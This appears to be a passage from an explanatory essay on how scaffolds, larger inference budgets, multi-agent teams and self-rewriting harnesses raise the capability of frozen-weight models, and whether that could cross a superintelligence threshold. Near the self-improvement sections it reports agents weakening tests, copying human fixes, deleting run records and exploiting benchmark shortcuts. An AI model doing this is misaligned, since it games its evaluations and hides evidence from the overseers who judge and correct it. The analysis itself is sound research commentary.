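Huang and Yang ran the system on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. It solved five with each model, or 83% (the paper gives 85.7%). They compare this with tests by MathArena, an independent evaluation project, in which each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose its best. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. The comparison isn't exact, because these scores evidently include partial credit and the two methods didn't have matched budgets. But the baseline already used a lot of computation, so how the system used its tokens probably mattered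 as well as how many it used.

MathArena, an outside group, provided stronger evidence by running the system's published code on a university mathematics contest held after the code's release. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% in the system, with unchanged weights and no tools. That 37-point gain would have moved it from 92nd to 3rd place among 434 human contestants.

The system failed on the Olympiad's sixth problem with all three models. With Gemini, the proof relied on a false claim about how tiles could lie on a grid, and no revision fixed it. Passing five checks is also weaker evidence that a proof is correct when the same model writes and grades it. If a false proof had an independent 5% chance of passing each check, about one in three million would pass all five. But a model that misses a false claim in one check may well miss it in all five, so the actual rate could be much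 higher.

Huang and Yang got their results by revising drafts, but Land found that revision made his system worse because it reduced the variety of candidates. This is probably because the tasks differ: a proof with a gap often contains a sound idea worth keeping, while a wrong guess about a puzzle's rule is best abandoned.

Within a year, a model could solve problems of this kind without an outside system, as Claude Opus 5 showed by earning full marks at the 2026 Olympiad.

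### Success on cyber tasks by token budget

AISI's experiments vary only the budget, which makes the effect of computation itself easier to see. The budget counts everything the model reads and writes during a run, including text it rereads at each step. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular gave models far larger budgets than usual. In AISI's tests, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, up to 50 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the extra tokens than newer ones.

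AISI's later work suggests why a fixed token budget understates capability so much. The number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a skilled person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated exercise would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

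The upper figure in the rise from 2 to 14 hours is an extrapolation, because AISI says the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. The rate of progress also depends on the token budget. For models released over the past year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

It isn't clear where the gains end. When AISI first tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on long exercises, performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens. A later version's performance levelled off below that limit on one exercise, after it had completed most of the steps.

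### Where the gains level off

Extra inference compute helps less evenly in other subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks with budgets well above the usual ones. The models worked in a simple loop with compaction and could submit many answers in each run. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

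| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

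Scores on TerminalBench, a test of work at a computer's command line, seem to gain almost nothing from the larger budget, but that budget was less than 1.5 times the usual one. Per tenfold increase in budget, scores rose more than on Humanity's Last Exam, and all six models were still improving at the budget limit. On HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied so much between models that the averages are only a rough guide.

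Models often stopped making progress long before they ran out of tokens. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, more than 90% of failed runs ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. This may also explain why quadrupling the budget barely changed METR's result with Claude Code. A larger budget helps only if the model has something new to try or a way to detect its mistakes.

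The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as solved if any of its submissions was right. In half of the runs, the software told the model whether each answer was correct, which amounts to a perfect verifier. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting further answers added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. A user would gain less than even those 9 points, since the model might not end on its right answer. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

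McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that together had the same budget. The short runs raised the chance of at least one right answer from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, where a new guess takes little computation. On FrontierMath the chance rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and the three newest models did better with a single long run. Many short attempts can't replace a long one if the task needs a long chain of work, and newer models seem better able to sustain one.

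A model's score at a small budget doesn't show how much it would rise with a larger one. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the newer ones kept improving as the budget grew. Testing old and new models at one low budget would understate the difference between them.

### The cost of each further gain

Charts of inference compute usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each step multiplies the budget by ten. Ord points out that a straight line on such a chart means exponentially rising costs for equal gains, even though it looks like steady progress. If each doubling of the budget adds 3 percentage points, going from 20% to 50% takes ten doublings, which would raise the cost of a $10 run to about $10,000.

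Training is paid for once and serves every user, but inference compute is paid for on every task. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Ord imagined a system that could cost $1 an hour to run if its abilities came from training, but might cost $10,000 an hour if they came from inference compute. At the higher price, it might have little effect on the economy at first. He also recalled that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a task that a person would do for less than $5.

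In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that multiplying inference compute by 10 can improve performance by the same amount as multiplying pre-training compute by 3 to 10. The improvement often levels off after a few tenfold increases. Ord expects the gains to be largest on tasks whose answers can be checked objectively and on tasks that take people a long time.

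A tenfold increase in cost matters less when the starting cost is low. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. If a $10 attempt succeeds 5% of the time, one success costs about $200 on average, probably much less than an expert would charge for a long task. Costs could therefore rise by another 10 to 100 times before they rule out important work. AISI found that the cost per success on hard tasks first falls as the budget grows, because very short runs almost never succeed. It rises again when the extra tokens go to runs that can no longer succeed.

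Falling prices weaken the argument from cost further. Ord agrees that an expensive capability won't stay expensive. At the tenfold annual fall that Gundlach and colleagues cite, a $10,000 result would cost $10 after three years. But that rate is for a given level of performance, and much of the fall comes from newer models that do the same work with less computation. The cost of running a model with fixed weights should fall more slowly, because only cheaper chips and more efficient software can reduce it.

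Even so, on a task where each tenfold increase in computation adds 10 points, a tenfold fall in the price of running the old weights would add 10 points for the same money. People with only a few important problems to solve needn't wait for prices to fall, because they may still afford a very large budget for a single task even if high running costs limit how widely they can use the system.

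## Several agents at once, and scaffolds written by AI

Another way to use a large inference budget is to run several agents on one task at once. They may all run the same weights, but each has its own instructions and context window, and the scaffold determines how they share the work. Models can now also do part of the programming needed to build a scaffold. In the best-known experiment, an agent with frozen weights rewrote its own scaffold and raised its score on a set of bug-fixing tasks from 20% to 50%. Both methods have produced large gains, but some come from using more tokens, and many of the gains from automatic redesign disappear on new tasks.

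### Orchestrators, workers and reviewers

In an orchestrator-worker design, one copy of the model (the orchestrator) divides the task and gives each part to another copy (a worker). For the date bug, it might send one worker to find every function that handles dates and another to write tests for leap years. Each worker returns a short report, and the orchestrator combines the reports into a fix. Another copy with a different prompt (the reviewer) then looks for faults. The agents can also share files, so the reviewer can run the new tests without anyone copying them into its context.

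Together the workers can read far more text than fits in one context window, and they finish sooner because they work in parallel. But a worker's report loses detail, as compaction does. If the first worker doesn't mention that one function counts months from zero, the orchestrator can't account for it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss a coordination tax. A reviewer with the same weights as the worker may also share its mistake, as with Triframe's raters.

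The agents can run different models. Guo and colleagues describe scaffolds that send planning, coding and checking to separate models, which vary in ability and price. The capability of such a system depends on the models working together, so testing each one separately would not measure it.

### Separating cooperation from spending

A team of agents nearly always uses more tokens than one agent. In the notation used earlier, it changes both the scaffold s and the budget b. If s₁ and b₁ are the single agent's scaffold and budget, and s₂ and b₂ are the team's, the team's total gain is

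C(w, s₂, t, b₂) − C(w, s₁, t, b₁) = [C(w, s₁, t, b₂) − C(w, s₁, t, b₁)] + [C(w, s₂, t, b₂) − C(w, s₁, t, b₂)].

The first bracket is the single agent's gain from having the team's larger budget, and the second is the gain from cooperation. Suppose one agent scores 40%, the same agent scores 55% with the team's budget, and the team scores 60%. Cooperation then accounts for only 5 points of the team's 20-point gain.

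The difference in token use can be large. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its 2025 multi-agent research system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Google's AI co-mathematician, a multi-agent system from May 2026, scored 48% on the original FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. Comparing that score with the underlying model's usual score would still combine the two brackets, unless the model had as much compute as the whole system.

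Kim and colleagues designed their study to isolate the second bracket. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with the same prompts and tools for single agents and teams. They also matched the total number of rounds, so each member of a team had fewer rounds than an agent working alone. The teams had four designs:

- independent workers, whose answers the software simply joined together;
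- an orchestrator with workers;
- equals that discussed the task until they agreed;
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct discussion between workers.

The table compares the teams' average scores with a single agent's. The changes are relative, so a rise from 35% to 63% counts as about 81%.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Worst team result | Best team result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
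| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Workbench | Routine office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | −19% | +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Bug fixing | −15% | −2% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

In financial analysis, a single agent searched the news, then company filings, and often ran out of rounds before it had looked widely enough. The orchestrator design let workers search different sources in parallel and raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%. PlanCraft tasks depend on a sequence of moves, and some take only three: look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object. The orchestrator gave one worker the recipe and another the inventory, although a single agent could see both. The team used much of its budget on messages, and the score fell from 56.8% to 28.2%.

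Teams of agents tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less room to improve and coordination still added overhead. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model that picked the best design for 87% of the task configurations left out of the fit. But it explained only about 37% of the variation in scores, so it is much better at choosing a design than at predicting how well the design will do.

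In the study, independent workers amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when an orchestrator checked their work. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that ended in failure rose much less, to between 1.1 and 1.3 times the single agent's.

The fixed budget makes the comparison fair, but it also means the losses are limited evidence about maximum capability. A developer who wants the best result can give every worker a full budget and use one agent for tasks that don't divide well. The finance result is therefore more relevant than the average over all six benchmarks to what a model might achieve with unchanged weights. However, it comes from 2025 models, and Kim and colleagues cite work by Gao and colleagues in which the benefit of teams shrank as models improved.

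### How errors compound

A long task can fail even if the model is very reliable at each step. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any error ruins the result, the chance of completing n steps is

P = pⁿ.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will complete the task about 90% of the time. Its chance of success falls to 50% at about 69 steps in the first case and 693 in the second, so cutting the error rate to a tenth allows tasks about ten times as long. A scaffold that catches and repairs nine in ten errors would have the same effect without changing the model's weights.

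Agents usually do better on real work than this formula predicts, because they may notice a failed test and go back. But some errors stay hidden, and later steps build on them.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme remedy on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution had done well with up to five or six disks, which take at most 63 moves, but failed with more.

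Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, makes a separate model call for each move. The model receives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. Several calls answer the same question, and the system accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the chance that the right answer wins is

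1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The effect of requiring a larger lead is enormous, because each extra vote cuts the chance of an error by a factor of about p/(1 − p). The formula gives these chances of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error:

| Lead required (k) | Each vote 99% reliable | Each vote 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | practically 0 | 35% |
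| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per step. The work must be split into small pieces, because two long answers rarely match exactly and the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves in each call.

MAKER also discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format. In the experiment, answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. This filtering also reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, and requiring a lead of three votes, the system completed the whole puzzle without a mistake, though one move took 18 rounds of voting.

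The Towers of Hanoi suited the method unusually well:

- Meyerson and colleagues knew a complete strategy and put it in every prompt.
- A short description of the position contained everything the model needed for the next move.
- Each move had one correct answer, so the software could count identical votes.
- The moves were about equally hard, and the error rate did not rise noticeably with the number of disks.
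- Errors were nearly independent. In two runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice.

A few lines of ordinary code also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, and say they wanted to test whether models could carry out a very long plan. They distinguish this execution from insight, which means discovering a plan. In scientific research, nobody can supply the plan in advance, and a vote on which experiment to try next may have no clearly right answer.

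They tried a more general version in which agents also vote on how to divide the problem, and report promising preliminary results on multiplying large numbers. They conclude from this work that present models have nearly all the raw intelligence needed to build superintelligent systems. The million-step result supports a narrower conclusion, that a scaffold can make a small model extremely reliable at steps it already gets right most of the time, when someone knows how to divide the task into such steps.

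### Scaffold design as a search

People designed MAKER and the teams in Kim and colleagues' study. Automated scaffold design gives that job to a model. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, describe the method as a loop of four stages:

1. The system runs the current scaffold on a set of tasks and looks for recurring failures.
2. A model proposes a change to the scaffold's code or instructions.
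3. The system tests the changed scaffold, ideally on other tasks as well.
4. It keeps the change if the results are better, and the loop starts again.

This resembles AlphaEvolve's search, except that the program being revised is the agent's own scaffold. A separate model can propose the changes, but in *Self-Harness* (2026), the same fixed model attempts the tasks and proposes the changes.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is an early and influential example. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement, but it replaces the proof with a test on programming tasks. The first agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two simple tools, one for typing commands and one for editing whole files. In each of 80 rounds, an agent read records of its own failures, chose a feature to add and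 edited its own code.

The system kept every new agent that could still edit code, including those that scored worse than their parent. Agents with high scores and few descendants were more likely to produce the next version. Keeping the lower-scoring agents preserved ideas that only became useful later, and the best agent's ancestors include two that scored worse than their own parents.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
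|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (subset) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, programming in several languages | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench agent moved to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench agent moved to o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench agent moved to Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent moved to SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The transfer to Polyglot is the strongest result, because the agent did nearly as well as one developed on those tasks, even though the system had never used them in its search. The new features, such as viewing part of a file and replacing a single passage, were also useful in general. The gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows that a scaffold designed with one model can help a later model even more.

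But the starting agent was deliberately simple, which left much room to improve. A newer model scored no higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in this scaffold, so it was probably limiting both models. The best agent only matched the leading open-source scaffold that people had written for SWE-bench, and scored below the best commercial ones. Some of its gain also came from making several attempts and having a model choose between them, which uses more inference compute. Zhang and colleagues chose the best agent by its score on the same tasks they used for the 50% figure, so that figure is likely to be a little high.

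### Successors in 2026

Later systems look for failures more systematically and test each change more strictly. *AutoSaddler* (2026) traces failed runs to the part of the scaffold that caused them. After learning from one group of tasks, it raised the score on GAIA2, a test of general-purpose agents, by 5.9 points to 57.4%, and by 5.6 points with a different model. On the tasks used for development, it reached 67.7% after 391 runs, while a competing system, Meta-Harness, peaked at 61.5% after 1,400.

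*MemoHarness* (2026) reports that its search helped most on long, multi-step tasks and less on short programming problems that the model could mostly solve already. A scaffold it developed on command-line tasks raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score by 5.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro and by 3 points on each of two other tests.

Transfer has been weaker when the new tasks are very different. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes an experiment that improved Claude Code over four rounds, using just three tasks in computer-system optimisation. The changes helped with other tasks of that kind and with another model, but produced no clear gain on unrelated research tasks. Using a broader selection of tasks to make the improvements might have worked better.

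### How much of the gain survives scrutiny

Like AlphaEvolve, an automatic scaffold search can raise its score by exploiting loopholes. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent must find and move objects. Meta-Harness raised a very small model's success rate by 100 points with a scaffold that never called the model. The scaffold was a 503-line program with built-in lists of where each object was likely to be.

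Ding and colleagues divided the gain from each search into three parts. To measure overfitting, they removed benchmark-specific shortcuts from the new scaffold and recorded how far the score fell. To measure the effect of compute, they gave the original scaffold the same inference budget as the new one. The remainder is the most that could come from a better design, because it may still include shortcuts they missed.

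They applied this method to three search systems and 11 models, in 25 combinations of system, model and benchmark. In the 21 combinations with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%, leaving at most 32% for better design. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) cites several other studies in which the gains from scaffolds vanished when the simpler system had the same budget.

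Claude Opus 4.8 designed its own scaffold in three of these combinations. On a mathematics test, its score rose by 48.6 points, entirely through shortcuts. On a test of creative associations, three quarters of the gain came from extra computation. On SWE-bench Verified, its score did not rise.

The bug-fixing results looked better with Meta-Harness and four smaller models, which gained 8 to 33 points, mostly from the remainder. But two of the four new scaffolds did worse than the originals on tasks the search had not used, so even the remainder can be misleading.

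The averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Six of the 21 significant gains came from ALFWorld, an artificial benchmark full of patterns that a program can exploit. *CoTrace* (2026) cites a more favourable finding by Yang and colleagues that automatic scaffold design can give small models much of the performance of leading ones. That doesn't show that the strongest models can improve as much.

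Shah and Kathrotia recommend small changes, each tied to a recurring failure, and a final test on tasks not used in the search. They also warn that the system must not have access to its own grader. In studies they review, agents copied human corrections from a project's history, weakened the tests or deleted records of their runs. A system with frozen weights can therefore appear to improve steadily while its real ability stays the same.

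### Whether the improvement continues

Gains become harder to get as a scaffold improves. *TransHarness* (2026) gives a simple formula for this. If the current scaffold succeeds on a share p₀ of the tasks, and a change repairs a fraction r of the failures but breaks a fraction q of the successes, the net gain is

Δ = (1 − p₀)r − p₀q.

Suppose a change repairs half of the failures and breaks 5% of the successes. It would raise a 20% success rate by 39 percentage points, but a 90% success rate by only half a point. The small gain at 90% applies to one set of tasks, and a harder set would leave more room for improvement.

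Running a search for longer doesn't necessarily help. *StudyBench* (2026) followed five self-improvement methods on Qwen3-8B, a small model, including two that left the weights unchanged. In each of three runs, one of these two, ACE, made all its progress in the first 8.5 of 62.5 hours of computing time. The other four methods also ended in a plateau or a decline. But ACE revises the model's instructions, whereas a system that can rewrite its whole scaffold has more ways to improve.

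The best evidence for improvement that builds on itself is a control experiment by Zhang and colleagues. In one version of their system, the original agent made every change, so the improved agents never made changes themselves. That version's gains tapered off quickly, while the full system kept improving. This suggests that better agents also made better changes, at least over 80 rounds.

However, Shah and Kathrotia report that, above a basic level of competence, medium-sized models propose scaffold changes about as useful as those from leading models. If a much stronger model is hardly better at improving a scaffold, a slightly better scaffold is unlikely to speed up further improvement. The finding comes mainly from changes to prompts and written instructions, and may not hold for more difficult redesigns.

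The Darwin Gödel Machine used fixed rules to choose which agent to modify. Newer systems change those rules too. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by the success of its descendants as well as its own. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system that can edit its own improvement procedure, with reported gains in several fields. An editable procedure removes one limit on the search, but the same model still has to generate the changes.

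Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have produced further gains. Their run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and they expect the frozen model's abilities to limit what the system can discover. They suggest that the system could get past that limit if it were allowed to rewrite its own training program and update the model's weights.

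## Whether unchanged weights could cross a superintelligence threshold

A model that tests below a superintelligence threshold might later become part of a system above it without new training, because better scaffolds, new tools and more inference compute can all arrive after the test. The likelihood depends on how far below the threshold the model starts and how many kinds of task the threshold covers. There is good evidence that models just below a given capability threshold can cross it this way, and that some large jumps occur in single fields. None of the experiments described so far shows a jump in nearly every field at once, which today's models would need to cross a superintelligence threshold.

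### The argument and the distance to the line

In the notation used earlier, the argument has four steps:

1. A test runs the weights w in one set-up and finds that C(w, s₀, t₀, b₀) < T.
2. The same weights score higher in other set-ups.
3. Some of those set-ups become available only after the test.
4. A deployed system may therefore reach T although nobody has changed w.

Step 2 is well established, for example by GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. There is less evidence for step 3, because Astra's better set-up already existed at the time of the test. Huang and Yang's solver-and-critic system is a better example of step 3, since they built it around models that companies had already trained.

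The first three steps show only that the score can rise after the test. Let d = T − C(w, s₀, t₀, b₀) be the model's distance from the threshold, and let G be the gain from the best set-up that becomes available later. The system crosses the threshold if G ≥ d.

Almost any gain would take a model just below the threshold across it. Anthropic's two published scores for Opus 5 with tools on Humanity's Last Exam differ by 1.1 points, so a model one point short might cross when someone repeats the test. If progress is gradual, some models will probably score just below the threshold. For example, if each new model scores 5 points more than the last and later improvements to the set-up add 12 points, the last two or three models that tested below the threshold could all cross it.

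A model far below the threshold needs a very large gain to cross it. One way to compare gains is by the odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% multiplied the odds by 4. Going from 5% to 90% multiplies them by 171, which would take nearly four such improvements in a row. Bigger jumps occur when the model lacks only one thing. In MAKER's million-move puzzle, for example, the model already had the strategy and lacked only reliability.

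Crossing a superintelligence threshold generally requires a large, broad gain. For nearly every kind of task k, the gain G(k) must be at least as big as the distance d(k) to the threshold. If a model were 5 points short in both research mathematics and medical conversations, a tenfold increase in tokens would bring it to the threshold only in mathematics, judging by the tests of McFadyen and colleagues.

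However, the gain doesn't have to be broad if the model already outperforms the best humans in most fields. Suppose a future model does so at everything except projects that last for weeks. A scaffold would then have to improve the model's performance only on those projects, and larger inference budgets tend to help with long tasks. A model with uneven abilities, like those of 2025, would need help in many more fields.

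### What intermediate steps make possible

One reason to think that fixed weights could never cross the threshold is that a network of fixed size might be unable to do the necessary computation. Current language models are transformers, in which each layer processes all the tokens in the context in parallel. In a single pass, a transformer can perform only as many successive stages of computation as it has layers.

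If a ball is under one of five cups and the cups are swapped repeatedly, the effect of each swap depends on where the ball was before it. A network with a fixed number of layers therefore probably can't track the ball through an arbitrarily long list of swaps in one pass. If the model writes down the ball's position after every swap, each pass has to handle only one swap. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows more generally that writing T intermediate steps raises the possible number of successive stages of computation to T.

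The length of the chain matters a great deal. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) compares short chains with longer ones, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) surveys the results for transformers with no chain and with an unlimited one. For an input of n tokens, the main findings are:

| Steps written before the answer | What transformers can compute |
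|---|---|
| None | As far as anyone has shown, only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve |
| About log n (10 steps for 1,000 tokens) | Little more, and still not route-finding on a map of one-way links, if NL ⊄ TC⁰ |
| About n | More, especially on problems that require one step after another |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in that kind of time |
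| No limit | Anything a computer can compute, under suitable assumptions |

The assumptions in the last row matter. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that many earlier proofs use a different transformer for each input length. They prove that a single transformer with finite precision can't evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought. When the input is long enough, rounding makes the signals for different positions repeat, and some tokens lose all influence on the output. They also prove that this limit disappears when transformers run in a loop with a memory and simple tools.

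### Computational universality with external memory

Most of these proofs concern what a transformer could do with suitable weights, which a trained model may not have. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) instead used an existing Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, without changing its weights.

He had the model simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other computer if its tape contains the right program. Schuurmans chose a very small one, with 15 internal states and two symbols. His scaffold repeats a short cycle:

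1. It fetches the next prompt from an external memory and fills in the symbol in the current cell.
2. The model returns the symbol to write, the direction to move and the name of the next prompt.
3. The scaffold stores these results in the memory and starts again.

At temperature zero, the model should give the same output whenever it receives the same prompt. Only 29 different prompts can occur, and Schuurmans checked that the model answered every one correctly. If each possible step is right, a computation of any length is right too. He also kept the scaffold's text processing too simple to be computationally universal by itself.

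A model that can read only a limited amount of text, and has no other memory, is equivalent to a machine with a finite number of states. The external memory removes that restriction. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, later did without the separate memory and text processing. With a single system prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied 2,027 rules. The software added each output to the end of a growing text, which served as the memory, and the model read that text through a short moving window. This is compatible with the limit that Qiao and colleagues found, because the model never had to take in the whole text at once.

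Universality is a much weaker property than it sounds. Running a model with 540 billion weights takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for every token, so each step of the simulated machine takes more than a trillion operations, while an ordinary chip needs only a few. The simulation was reliable because Schuurmans could check all 29 prompts in advance, which nobody can do for open-ended work. Even so, the model was brittle and couldn't reliably follow an "if-then-else" instruction, and some other models failed altogether.

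A universal machine still needs a program. A washing machine's microprocessor would also be universal if it had unlimited memory, but it couldn't discover a new drug without a program for doing so. In Schuurmans's system, the model only looked up entries in a table. His result shows that the system could run a superintelligent program if one exists, but gives no reason to think the model could find it.

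Because of universality, a system could also cross the threshold trivially, with a scaffold that contains the superintelligent program and a model that contributes nothing. The 503-line scaffold that solved household tasks without calling its model is a modest example of a scaffold doing all the work. The harder question is whether anyone can write a scaffold that gets superintelligent work out of the model's weights.

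### Training a model to do without its scaffold

A scaffold can give a model abilities that no model of its size has without one, unless training can always teach a model to do what its scaffold does. In that case, the scaffold's gains would show early what the next model could do without it.

Gai and colleagues tested this with tiny transformers of about 680,000 weights. In one task, the model wrote strings of 64 brackets of four types, in which every bracket had to close in the right order (a Dyck language). In the other, Sokoban, it had to push a box onto a target in a 5 × 5 grid. After each proposed step, one scaffold used a verifier to estimate the chance of still finishing correctly. The further that chance fell, the more likely the scaffold was to undo the step.

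For Sokoban they also used A* search, in which the scaffold keeps a list of positions and always explores the one with the lowest value of

f = g + h,

where g is the number of moves so far and h is the box's distance from the target. The model narrowed the search to its two most likely moves from each position.

They then trained "students" of the same size as the original model on records of the scaffold's runs and tested them without the scaffold. Students trained from scratch did worse than the original model. Students that started from the original weights stayed near its level, even with twenty times as many training records. The A* scaffold solved 98% to 99% of the puzzles, and none of these students came close.

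With larger student models, the gap to the A* scaffold shrank from 65 points to 13, and the largest students outperformed the backtracking scaffold on Sokoban. In an arithmetic task with 20 operations, the model matched its scaffold only after it was trained to write out at least 19 of the 20 steps.

The pretrained language model Qwen3-1.7B showed the same pattern. It solved about 31% of a set of competition problems on its own and 43.6% in a scaffold that made 85 calls and merged the solutions. A trained student model of the same size levelled off near 36%, while one with 4 billion weights scored higher than the scaffold.

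The theorem of Gai and colleagues, which uses the route-finding example described earlier, explains such a gap only for models with very short chains of thought. A chain of log₂ n steps, with two possible symbols at each step, can take only n forms, so a fixed-depth circuit can check them all at once. The proof does not cover reasoning models that write thousands of tokens. In the backtracking experiments, the scaffold also had a verifier that the student lacked, so the gap is partly due to missing information.

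The training method may explain some of it too. Gai and colleagues trained their students to imitate the scaffold's records directly. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Zero*, let the student work in a minimal scaffold while a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed each proposed action. The reviewer had guidance taken from a specialised scaffold and corrected actions that departed from it. Training on the corrected runs gave these success rates for Qwen3.5-9B:

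| Task | Untrained, minimal scaffold | Untrained, specialised scaffold | Trained, minimal scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing spreadsheets | 31.0% | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| Using simulated applications | 26.8% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Choosing ingredients for a chemical reaction | 12.0% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Average | 23.3% | 41.7% | 44.3% |

On the chemistry task, training the model to imitate the specialised scaffold's runs directly produced no gain or made it worse. A reviewer without the scaffold's guidance didn't help either, so a stronger teacher alone can't explain the improvement. But the trained model still trailed the specialised scaffold in chemistry, where the scaffold supplied specialist knowledge and a program for checking molecules. Habits such as inspecting a file before editing it were easier to train into the weights.

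In *Training with Harnesses*, Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026) also trained a model to do without its scaffold. On classifying chemical reactions, Qwen3-8B scored 30.1% alone and 79.0% with a scaffold that looked up similar cases. After training, it scored 90.8% without the scaffold and 83.6% with it. However, ordinary reinforcement learning on the same examples reached 90.0%, so most of the gain may have come from the examples. They also note that training can't replace live access to outside information. In image generation, *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026) reports that a trained system without the scaffold's added skills slightly outscored the original system with them.

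Training therefore captures some of what scaffolds add, especially good working habits. It has captured less of the gain from long searches, specialist knowledge and outside checks, and that gain may not show up in any test of the bare model.

### Reasons to doubt a crossing

Scaffold gains are uneven even for a strong model. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the specialised scaffolds that another AI model had developed. Its score rose by 16 points in chemistry and 1 point on spreadsheets, but fell by 1.8 points on the simulated applications. It had already scored 83% on spreadsheets and 96% on the applications without them, so it had less room to improve there. But limited room can't explain every small gain, and a broad superintelligence threshold allows very few fields in which scaffolds don't help.

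Wang and Huang point out that the theory predicts smaller gains as models grow, at least on tasks that a larger model can handle directly. If so, the models closest to the threshold would gain the least. The experiments give conflicting results on whether this happens.

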